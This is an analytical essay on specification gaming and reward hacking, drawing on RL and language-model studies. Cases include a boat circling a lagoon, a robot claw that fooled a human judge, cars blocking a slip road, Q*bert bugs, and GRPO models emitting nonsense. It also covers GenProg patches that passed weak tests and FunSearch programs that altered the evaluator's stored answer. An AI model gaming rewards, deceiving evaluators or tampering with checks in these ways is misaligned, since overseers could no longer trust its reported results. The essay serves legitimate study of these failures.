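An RL agent usually learns to maximize its discounted return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

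r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point earned 100 steps later is worth 0.37 points now.

Suppose a boat can either finish a race in 30 seconds for a single bonus of 300 points, or enter a lagoon that it can't leave, where it gets 30 points at the end of each ten-second lap. With one step per second and a discount factor γ of 0.99, finishing is worth 300 × 0.99³⁰, or 222 points. Circling the lagoon forever is worth 30 × 0.99¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or 284 points. Circling is therefore better, even though the bonus for finishing is ten times the reward for a lap.

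| Discount factor | Targets reappear after | Value of finishing | Value of circling | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 seconds | 222 | 284 | Circling |
| 0.99 | 20 seconds | 222 | 149 | Finishing |
| 0.96 | 10 seconds | 88 | 60 | Finishing |
| 0.90 | 10 seconds | 13 | 16 | Circling |

If the targets take 20 seconds to reappear, only every other lap scores, and finishing becomes the better policy. Lowering the discount factor to 0.96 has the same effect, because the later laps that made circling attractive then add little to the return. At 0.90, circling is better again, because the first lap scores after 10 seconds and the finish only after 30. A very patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.999, would need an even larger bonus to prefer finishing, more than 3,000 points.

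The agent finds the exploit by trial and error, not by making this calculation. Its first actions are more or less random, and a boat that steers at random will probably hit a target long before it crosses the finishing line. Training then reinforces whatever steering led to the target. In CoastRunners, the exploit was probably easier to find than the intended behaviour, as well as worth more.

### Rewards for progress

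Designers can create loops like this when they try to make a task easier to learn. If an agent earns reward only for finishing, it may never finish by chance and so have nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds a bonus for steps that seem like progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. The agent might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

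In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had this problem with an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while it approached the goal and lost nothing while it rode away.

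*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a simplified version. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for every move. If a designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining a point indefinitely by going forward and back. The solution is to also subtract 3 points for each move away from the goal. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

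The general form of this solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which might be minus the distance to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and his co-authors proved that this bonus never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original guarantee is for a potential that stays fixed, whereas many current methods revise their bonuses during training. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time,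 provided that the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent is in that state.

If an agent moves from A to B and back, its bonus for the first move is γΦ(B) − Φ(A). Its bonus for the second is γΦ(A) − Φ(B), which is multiplied by γ because it comes a step later. The Φ(B) terms cancel in the sum, leaving (γ² − 1)Φ(A). This is zero without discounting and small with it. With discounting, an agent that repeats the loop forever collects a total bonus of −Φ(A). An agent that goes straight from A to the goal also collects −Φ(A), as long as the goal's potential is zero, because the potentials in between cancel in the same way. The agent gains nothing extra by looping, since the bonus adds the same amount to every policy.

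Whether potential-based shaping would have kept the boat out of the lagoon depends on what counts as the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward added to the real goal of finishing. If so, a potential-based bonus would have rewarded progress along the course and penalised going back, so laps of the lagoon would have gained the boat nothing. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's own score and the agent's only training reward. By the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus would not have changed which behaviour that reward favoured, which was circling.

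### What agents learn from shaped rewards

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of bonus on agents that had to cross a small grid and could see only nearby squares. One bonus, like the bicycle's, rewarded agents for approaching the goal and did not penalize them for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that an agent could collect about 2.0 in discounted bonuses by going back and forth between two neighbouring squares, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was less than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

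The potential-based bonuses left the best policy unchanged but could still mislead an agent that hadn't found it yet. In one task, a line of lava crossed the grid, and an agent that stepped into it died. Early in training, more than twice as many agents died in the lava with a potential based on straight-line distance as with no bonus. The potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava, because the theorem requires this wherever an attempt ends. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 immediately, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total over a whole attempt either way, and an agent that dies misses the reward for reaching the goal, but an agent has to learn this from experience.

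Some agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned, even with a potential based on the shortest open path. So we can't conclude from circling alone that an agent's reward favours it.

Some researchers now use language models to write the reward function. The generated rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) did not follow the potential-based formula, so they lacked its guarantee. The paper notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't build up through repetition, though it may still change which route an agent prefers. A bonus given at every step is riskier because it can reward an agent for putting off finishing.

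### Shields, monsters and flowers

Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate RL agent controls each unit of an army. They rewarded the agents for reducing enemy units' hit points or shields. But units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate their shields over time. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared enemy units they could have killed, let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

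For instance, an enemy with 100 hit points and 50 shield points would yield 150 points of damage if the agents killed it at once, but 250 if they let its shields recover fully twice first. This is the same problem as with the bicycle, because the agents earned reward when the shields went down and lost none when they came back. With a potential equal to minus the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents would have lost points as the shields recovered.

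Agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge could also score points without getting closer to the game's goal. That goal, bringing an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon, is so hard that an agent rewarded only for achieving it would learn nothing. Designers therefore commonly use the game score as the reward, and the score also counts killing monsters and collecting gold. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there instead of progressing.

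In another case that Dharna and colleagues collected, a reward for exploration made an agent stand still. Whidden was training an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from any it had seen. The agent left the first room quickly but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. It was never rewarded twice for the same screen, so a rule against repeated rewards would not have helped. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

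### The claw that only seemed to grasp

Clark and Amodei suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. This is plausible, since anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained agents on human preferences by having a person compare short video clips of the agent. Developers now train language models in a similar way, using comparisons of written answers.

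In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while a person evaluated its attempts from a single viewpoint. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding it. The person could not easily judge depth, so the hand only had to line up with the object to look right, while an actual grasp also required the right distance and well-timed fingers. A hand that moves at random will line up with an object far more often than it picks one up, and an evaluator who can't tell the difference will reward both.

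The researchers fixed this problem for this task by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, but difficulty judging depth was only one possible weakness in the check. Pan and colleagues cite an agent from the same research that hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point.

Dharna and colleagues present the claw as a case in which a model can learn to "deceptively shape" what a person sees. The judge certainly had a false belief, but the agent didn't need a notion of a judge to cause it, just as the Avida organisms didn't need a notion of Ofria's test.

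### Nine flawed rewards

All of these cases became known because someone noticed odd behaviour. Pan and colleagues started from flaws in the reward instead. They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each task and wrote nine proxy rewards across the four tasks, each departing from the true reward in a known way. They trained agents on the proxies, mostly varying the size of the neural network, and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

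| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell with larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims with the wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure in place of the right one | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right aim, measured in only part of the area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars that had to join a highway from a slip road. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the highway travel at 25 metres per second if nobody joins. If two cars join, those two average 15 metres per second and the other 20 slow to 22. Blocking the slip road then raises the average speed of all 22 cars from 21.4 to 22.7 metres per second, even though the two on the slip road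 never arrive.

The change from merging to blocking was abrupt, as were three others. The agent behaved acceptably until its network passed a certain size, when the proxy reward jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions and warn that extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted them. A sudden change makes sense when two policies have little in common. In the lagoon example, half a lap earns nothing, so an agent that gradually got better at steering might keep finishing races until it could complete a lap, then switch completely. The thresholds are approximate, however, because the researchers had only 10 to 23 clearly classified policies for each of the proxies they later used to test detection methods.

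The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some in which training on the proxy lowered the true reward, so checking for a positive correlation would not have been enough either. Only the traffic task that replaced journey time with speed had a negative correlation.

Whether five of the nine cases count as failures depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counted as a failure because the true reward included the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's expected costs. Many health officials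 and doctors would be content with either result, but the traffic failures are much harder to defend.

In the other four cases, larger networks did not lower the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents still exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

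Pan and colleagues used three RL algorithms, but never two on the same task, so their study shows the effect of an agent's capability more clearly than the effect of its optimizer. Within RL, it supports Krakovna and colleagues' prediction that a better agent may find an exploit that a weaker one misses. The more recent comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggests the same is true of language models, though they did not look for a model size at which gaming suddenly begins.

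Theorists have also asked when a proxy is safe to optimize. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which cites the boat and Layzell's radio circuits as examples of the problem, calls a pair of rewards unhackable if a policy change that raises one can never lower the other. Non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if an agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. But the boat could vary its steering and timing in endless ways, and OpenAI did not know that circling was one of them until the agent found it.

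## Different optimizers given the same score: Q*bert and language-model fine-tuning

Sims's falling creatures and Ha's falling walker resemble each other, but they had different bodies, simulators and scores. A matched comparison gives two optimizers the same environment and score. If both find an exploit, the result can't be due to two environments that happened to share a flaw. If only one finds it, the difference must come from the optimizer, the amount of search or luck, since the flaw was there for both. Separate anecdotes rarely provide this evidence, because researchers seldom report that an optimizer failed to find an exploit.

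The optimizers also need comparable amounts of optimization, since a method that tests more candidates has more chances to find an exploit. They need many runs too, because an optimizer that finds an exploit in 10% of its runs has a 73% chance of missing it in three runs, but only a 4% chance in 30. Finally, the researchers need one rule for what counts as an exploit. The two surveys that discussed robots walking without their feet had no such rule and classified similar gaits differently.

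### Two evolution strategies on Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player completes each level by hopping around a pyramid of platforms to change their colours. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared two evolution strategies on this and seven other Atari games. Both strategies adjust the 1.7 million weights of a neural network that chooses joystick moves from the screen image. In each round, they make 798 variants of the network by adding random noise to its weights, and each variant plays one game.

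The simpler strategy, which dates from the 1970s, moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring variants. The other, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, uses the ranks of all 798 variants to estimate the direction in which the score rises, then moves the network in that direction. Its estimate has the same form as the one in REINFORCE, the RL algorithm that Ha adapted. The comparison is therefore between a plain evolutionary method and one close to RL, though both score only whole games.

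The researchers trained networks with each strategy in three separate runs. They tested each final network on 30 games, each starting with a random number of idle moves. The table gives each run's mean score on Q*bert, with the three runs for each strategy ordered by score.

| Strategy | Training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
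| Gradient-like | 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
| Simple | 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| Gradient-like | 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The score of 263,242 comes from a bug. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the agent gained points very quickly, reaching nearly a million before the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record for an algorithm was around 24,000, and the game's counter, which only goes up to 99,999, rolled over many times. The developers of the original Q*bert, a different version of the game, did not know about the bug.

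The agent could not trigger it reliably. The same network got a low score in 22 of the 30 tests, although the tests differed only in the idle moves at the start. No single game therefore scored close to the mean, which eight scores of about 975,000 and 22 of about 4,400 would produce. By contrast, all three networks from the gradient-like strategy scored exactly the same in every test.

This is weak evidence that the simple strategy is better at finding such bugs. If one of the six five-hour runs was going to find the bug regardless of its optimizer, there was a 50% chance that it would be one of the simple strategy's runs. The simple strategy also had more chances, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it three times with each of five other parent population sizes. Across all eight games, the two strategies performed about equally well. After five hours, the simple strategy did significantly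 better in nine of 24 paired runs and worse in seven.

A real difference between the strategies is still plausible, because they weight variants differently. The simple strategy gives the best variant 8.2% of the total weight and the tenth best 3.4%. The gradient-like strategy gives those two variants almost equal weight, so a single variant that finds a rare trick by chance affects the next round much less. Both strategies use only the order of the scores, so a variant that comes first with a million points counts the same as one that comes first narrowly.

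Behaviours that are easy to reach appeared much more consistently. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs ended with an agent that dived to the sea floor, shot left and right, and died when its oxygen ran out. This was a poor policy, not an exploit, but it scored far more than random play, and the evolution strategies had trouble improving on it.

### Jumping off the pyramid with an enemy

The simple strategy found another Q*bert exploit, in which the agent stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it repeatedly waited until an enemy was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned points.

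Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. In the first account, the agent used the scoring rules as written, like the boat in the lagoon. In the second, it relied on a software fault, like Sims's twitching swimmers. The second account may be a correction, since Chrabaszcz and Hutter contributed to both papers and the second cites the first, but it doesn't mention the difference. Neither paper reports how many runs found this exploit.

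Neither paper tested whether a standard deep RL algorithm would find the two exploits. The earlier record of 24,000 suggests that no leading agent had made much use of the blinking platforms. But many deep RL agents train on a different score from the one in published tables, because their designers clip each reward, usually to between −1 and 1, to keep training stable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and they think this made their agents focus on high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main aim. In Space Invaders, for example, their best agent hit the mother ship every time it appeared.

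Suppose killing an enemy is worth 500 points and changing a platform's colour is worth 25. With the full score, one kill is worth 20 platforms. With clipping, one kill is worth one platform, so waiting for an enemy looks much less attractive than hopping around the pyramid. Clipping might do little to discourage an agent from exploiting the blinking platforms, though, if those points arrive in many small amounts. Either way, an RL agent with clipped rewards and an evolution strategy with unclipped rewards train on different scores, even if a table reports both results in game points.

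### The NetHack hallucination

The NetHack experiment in which an agent hallucinated the Oracle instead compared different rewards under the same RL algorithm. *Motif* (Klissarov et al., 2023) describes the experiment and gives the agent's success rate as about 30%, not the 40% that Dharna and colleagues report.

The task gave a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle and nothing for anything else. Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. They asked a language model, Llama 2, to compare pairs of game messages, such as "The door opens", and trained a reward model to predict Llama 2's preferences. Agents that received both rewards learned the hallucination trick, but those that received only the Oracle reward did not.

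The trick is hard to complete by chance. An agent may have to survive for thousands of turns before it meets a yellow mold, and once it is hallucinating, it must not attack the next monster, even if that monster attacks it. Agents trained with the second reward learned to fight and stay alive, which made them much more likely to complete the trick.

This fits the view that more competent agents find more exploits, but competence alone did not determine which behaviour the agents learned. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the resulting agents went down through the dungeon and found the real Oracle. Agents also succeeded, though less often, on a version of the task that did not count a hallucinated Oracle. The method could therefore produce the intended solution, and small differences in the second reward affected whether agents learned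 it or the shortcut.

### Best-of-n sampling and RL against one reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made a much closer comparison for language models, between best-of-n sampling and the RL algorithm PPO. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, the language model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the method returns the highest-scoring one. PPO trained the language model on the same reward model's scores.

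Collecting human judgements on every answer would have been expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people. The researchers call its scores gold scores. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, the proxies, and optimized against those. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to it:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

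RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the optimized one. The coefficients α and β differ between the methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α reflects how much the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement.

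For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.91 and a d of 2.43. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score rises by 2.43 × (1 − 0.2 × 2.43), or 1.25. The gold score peaks when d is α/(2β), which here is 2.5 and corresponds to about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is 3.16 and the gain falls to 1.16, even though the chosen answers would have higher proxy scores. The researchers fitted their best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

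The RL curve peaks when log d is α/β − 1. If α is 0.75 and β is 0.3, the peak is at a d of 4.5, with a gain of 1.34. RL can move the model further than best-of-n before the gold score falls, which makes it seem much safer. But Gao and colleagues found that RL also takes more divergence to achieve the same improvement, since a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked more alike. RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but eventually reached a higher gold score. Which method appears to overoptimize more can therefore depend on whether they are compared by divergence or by proxy score.

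Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so the fall in gold score can't depend on anything specific to RL training. This is good evidence for the general view, at least for learned reward models. Wang and colleagues report the same problem with a third method, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. However, the experiment with best-of-n and RL does not show that the two methods found the same exploits, because it compared scores and not the content of the answers. One method might have favoured longer answers and the other more confident ones.

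Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This result also differs from what Pan and colleagues found in simulated traffic, where larger networks often did worse on the true reward. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

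### Fine-tuning a language model with an evolution strategy

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune models with billions of weights, which researchers had long assumed would be impractical. They used only 30 noisy copies of the model per round, and reported that their method was less prone to reward hacking than RL.

They tested this by training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, to give shorter answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and a reference answer, so the best score was zero. The reward did not depend on whether the answer was correct. For the request "Name one primary color", the reference answer was "Red". "Blue" is also correct but would score −1 because it is one character longer, while a meaningless string such as "#%!" would get a perfect score.

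The RL method was GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO could include a penalty for moving away from the original model, while the evolution strategy had none. Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, and seem to have rescaled the rewards they report, since the reward formula can't give a positive number.

| Method | KL penalty | Mean reward | Mean divergence | Hacking seen |
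|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, less noise | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, more noise | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

With no penalty or a small one, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols. The evolution strategy earned similar or higher rewards without doing this, so weak optimization doesn't explain why it didn't hack the reward.

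Eight runs are too few to establish that the evolution strategy resists reward hacking. If it hacked the reward in 31% of runs on average, it would still have a 5% chance of completing eight runs without doing so. Qiu and colleagues write that GRPO hacked the reward "sometimes", without giving the number of runs. They also left the hacked runs out of the averages, so the rows for GRPO with little or no penalty describe only runs without reward hacking. The comparison also covers only one model and one simple reward.

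Their explanation is that an evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of models. Suppose one setting of the weights produces nonsense of exactly the right length and scores 1, but nine out of ten noisy copies of it get the length wrong and score 0. The neighbourhood averages 0.1. If another setting gives concise, sensible answers that score 0.9, and its noisy copies do too, the evolution strategy will select that setting, whereas a method that scored only the exact weights would select the nonsense. GRPO also makes a random choice at every word or symbol, which gives it many chances to sample rewarding nonsense and then reinforce it.

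Qiu and colleagues say that direct evidence for this mechanism is still lacking. If it is right, evolution strategies should avoid exploits that work only for very precise weights but still find exploits that work after small changes. Ha's falling walker is an exploit of the second kind, because its very tall body would still fall a long way if it were slightly shorter. An exploit that tolerates small changes to the weights is not necessarily reliable during play. In Q*bert, an evolution strategy kept a network that usually failed to trigger the bug when the start of the game changed slightly.

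There seems to be no published replication of the conciseness experiment, but other studies have compared the two methods in different respects. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), Abdi and colleagues report that an evolution strategy changed the model's weights more than GRPO did and caused it to lose existing abilities. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, took the low divergence in the table as a sign that the model had kept its abilities. The findings are compatible, since large changes to the weights can have small effects on the answers to a particular set of questions. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticises the forgetting result for relying on one model, one training task and one test of other abilities, and argues that neither measure of change has proved to be a general predictor of forgetting.

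### Four methods looking for loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, come closest to meeting all the requirements for a matched comparison. They built 72 simulated environments, each with rules and a way of scoring plans made under them. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then measured the share of the removed amendments that matched a loophole used in a method's plans. In one environment, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved on air fares and 50 points for arriving. RL produced a plan that included hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination and getting off at the connection.

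Four methods used the same language model and generated the same number of plans. Best-of-n generated all its plans in one pass. Repeated prompting told the model which loopholes were already closed and asked again. Evolutionary prompting had a language model combine and mutate earlier attempts. Reinforcement learning was the only method that changed the model's weights.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented rules | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
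|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| RL | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that changing the weights finds loopholes that other methods can't match. The results for real regulations partly support this. There, 91% of RL's plans matched a known loophole, against 79–84% for the other methods. But RL only equalled evolutionary prompting on the invented rules, and it came well behind best-of-n in the fictional worlds. The researchers suggest that the invented rules contained a few planted loopholes, which left little to discover after the early rounds. RL did over 15 percentage points better on both invented sets when it had trained on the real regulations instead, though that figure is for the best of several checkpoints.

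All four methods found a substantial share of the loopholes, including best-of-n, which received no feedback between plans. Much of the knowledge they needed was probably already in the language model, whose training text likely included discussions of tax avoidance, cheap air fares and similar subjects. Because all four methods drew on the same model's knowledge, their agreement is less informative about optimizers in general. An evolutionary algorithm that starts from random programs would have had none of that knowledge.

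A separate language model judged every method's plans by the same test, and its verdicts matched human ones in 93 of 100 sampled cases. The judge sometimes gave credit for a plan that merely did what an amendment required. The percentages don't show whether the methods found the same loopholes, since two methods that each found half might have found different halves.

### Which exploits the optimizers shared

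The best evidence that different optimizers can fail in the same way is that the gold score fell under both best-of-n and RL. Different search methods also found loopholes in the same simulated regulations. In both cases, the optimizers started from a capable language model and could reach high-scoring answers without having to discover a long sequence of actions.

The blinking platforms, the hallucinated Oracle and the nonsense answers each appeared under one training method but not under the method it was compared with. The Oracle case involved a different reward, so it is weak evidence about optimizers. The other two results come from a handful of runs. In Q*bert, the gradient-like strategy may never have found the bug, while in the conciseness experiment, the evolution strategy may have found nonsense answers and moved away from them. Only moving away from an exploit would be a reason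 to trust the optimizer.

Researchers could test whether an optimizer fails to find an exploit or discourages its use by starting each optimizer from a model that already uses the exploit. If the gradient-like strategy kept using the blinking platforms, it would have failed earlier because it hadn't found the exploit. If an evolution strategy started from a model that GRPO had trained to produce nonsense, and trained it to give real answers again under the same reward, that would be much stronger evidence that the optimizer itself discourages this kind of hacking.

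## Programs evolved to pass tests, by random edits and by language models

Researchers in automated program repair have run several search methods on the same bugs and tests, and counted how many of the repairs actually fixed the bug. Both practices are rare in the literature on specification gaming. Much of the repair research concerns GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that edits a faulty program until it passes its tests.

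GenProg starts with the buggy program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and other tests for behaviour that should stay the same. Each candidate is a set of edits. GenProg can delete a statement or copy one from elsewhere in the program, but it can't write new code. A candidate's score is the number of tests it passes, and higher-scoring candidates are likely to have more offspring.

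Lehman and colleagues report that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because nothing in it was out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time.

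In another experiment, the test scored programs on how closely their output matched target outputs stored in text files. After several generations, many broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test gave full marks if the files were missing. Because this raised every candidate's score, selection could not favour the one that had deleted them. Sims's creatures became tall over many rounds of selection, but a single lucky edit may have been enough to produce this exploit.

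### How many repairs were real

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues checked the patches from GenProg and two related systems. They ran the patched programs on the original test inputs, compared the outputs with the correct ones, and then examined the patches that passed.

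| System | Patches checked | Passed their own tests | Equivalent to one deletion | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (evolution) | 414 | 110 | 104 | 5 |
| RSRepair (random search) | 120 | 44 | 37 | 4 |
| AE (skips edits it recognises as equivalent) | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 |

A patch counts as a deletion if it has the same effect as removing one statement or block, or as making the program return or exit early. Deletion is sometimes the right repair, and all five of GenProg's correct patches were deletions.

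Most of GenProg's patches failed the recheck because the original tests were weaker than they looked. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, whatever image it produced. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could break the script that was checking it. If the script crashed, GenProg counted the test as passed, because it discarded the part of the exit code that recorded a crash. Of the 196 PHP patches, only 29 actually passed the tests.

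Of the 110 patches that did pass, 105 were wrong. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed the bug, so deleting the feature made every test pass. One bug was a faulty integer overflow check in libtiff. The patches removed the check, which restored a vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

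GenProg often produced several patches for one bug, so counting bugs is fairer than counting patches. Eighteen bugs had at least one passing patch, and only two had a correct one. The GenProg developers had chosen the bugs, so Qi and colleagues are unlikely to have picked unusually bad cases. But 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes to the software. Other researchers later ran GenProg and two other tools on 224 bugs in Java programs. They examined 42 passing patches by hand and judged only eight to be undoubtedly correct.

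Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. GenProg could rarely have done better, because the edits it could make seldom included a correct patch. A later system's wider range of possible edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have made only three of those.

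### Random search finds the same false repairs

RSRepair makes the same kinds of edit as GenProg but chooses them at random, without breeding from the better candidates. In a 2014 abstract reproduced in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, RSRepair's developers reported that it needed fewer trial patches and fewer test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 bugs.

Qi and colleagues explain that evolution might not have helped because most of the programs failed only one test. An unrepaired program therefore scored just one point less than a repaired one, with no partial success for selection to build on. They also found that for 14 of the 24 bugs, none of the RSRepair patches they checked passed the tests when the tests were run properly, so the comparison partly measured how quickly each method could find a patch that a faulty test would accept.

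They then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It works through a fixed list of fewer than 1,700 possible changes for each bug. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs, including all 18 for which GenProg had found one. It found correct patches for three of the 27.

A simple model shows why the choice of search method made so little difference. If one random edit in 500 passes the tests by deleting something, and one in 50,000 is a correct repair, a search that stops at the first passing edit will return a false repair 99% of the time. A faster search will find a passing edit sooner, but it will change those odds only if it makes correct repairs easier to reach relative to false ones.

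Evolution, random search and a fixed list all produced the same kind of false repair on the same bugs, which strongly supports the general view. We can therefore learn little about evolution from GenProg's failures, which came from weak tests and from a set of edits in which deletions were common and real repairs rare. Sims's falling creatures are different, because selection could build on each small gain in height. RSRepair's developers recommended comparing random search with every repair method that uses an optimizer. The same comparison would be useful for exploits, because it can show whether the optimizer did more than keep what passed.

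### Evolution with a language model proposing the changes

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, keeps the evolutionary loop but has a language model write and revise the candidate programs, which an automated evaluator runs and scores. One problem was to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid such that no three lie on a line. The language model wrote functions that ranked the points, and the researchers' own code used each ranking to build a set. After the researchers noticed a symmetry in some high-scoring programs and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry, FunSearch produced the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years.

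The score for this problem was close to the intent, because any larger set that obeys the rule is a discovery. But the evaluator had to run code that the language model had written, so the code could interfere with the evaluation. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about several exploits that the team saw over time. Some programs altered their own inputs or variables that they shared with other code. Others returned the wrong type of number or triggered special cases in the scoring code. FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

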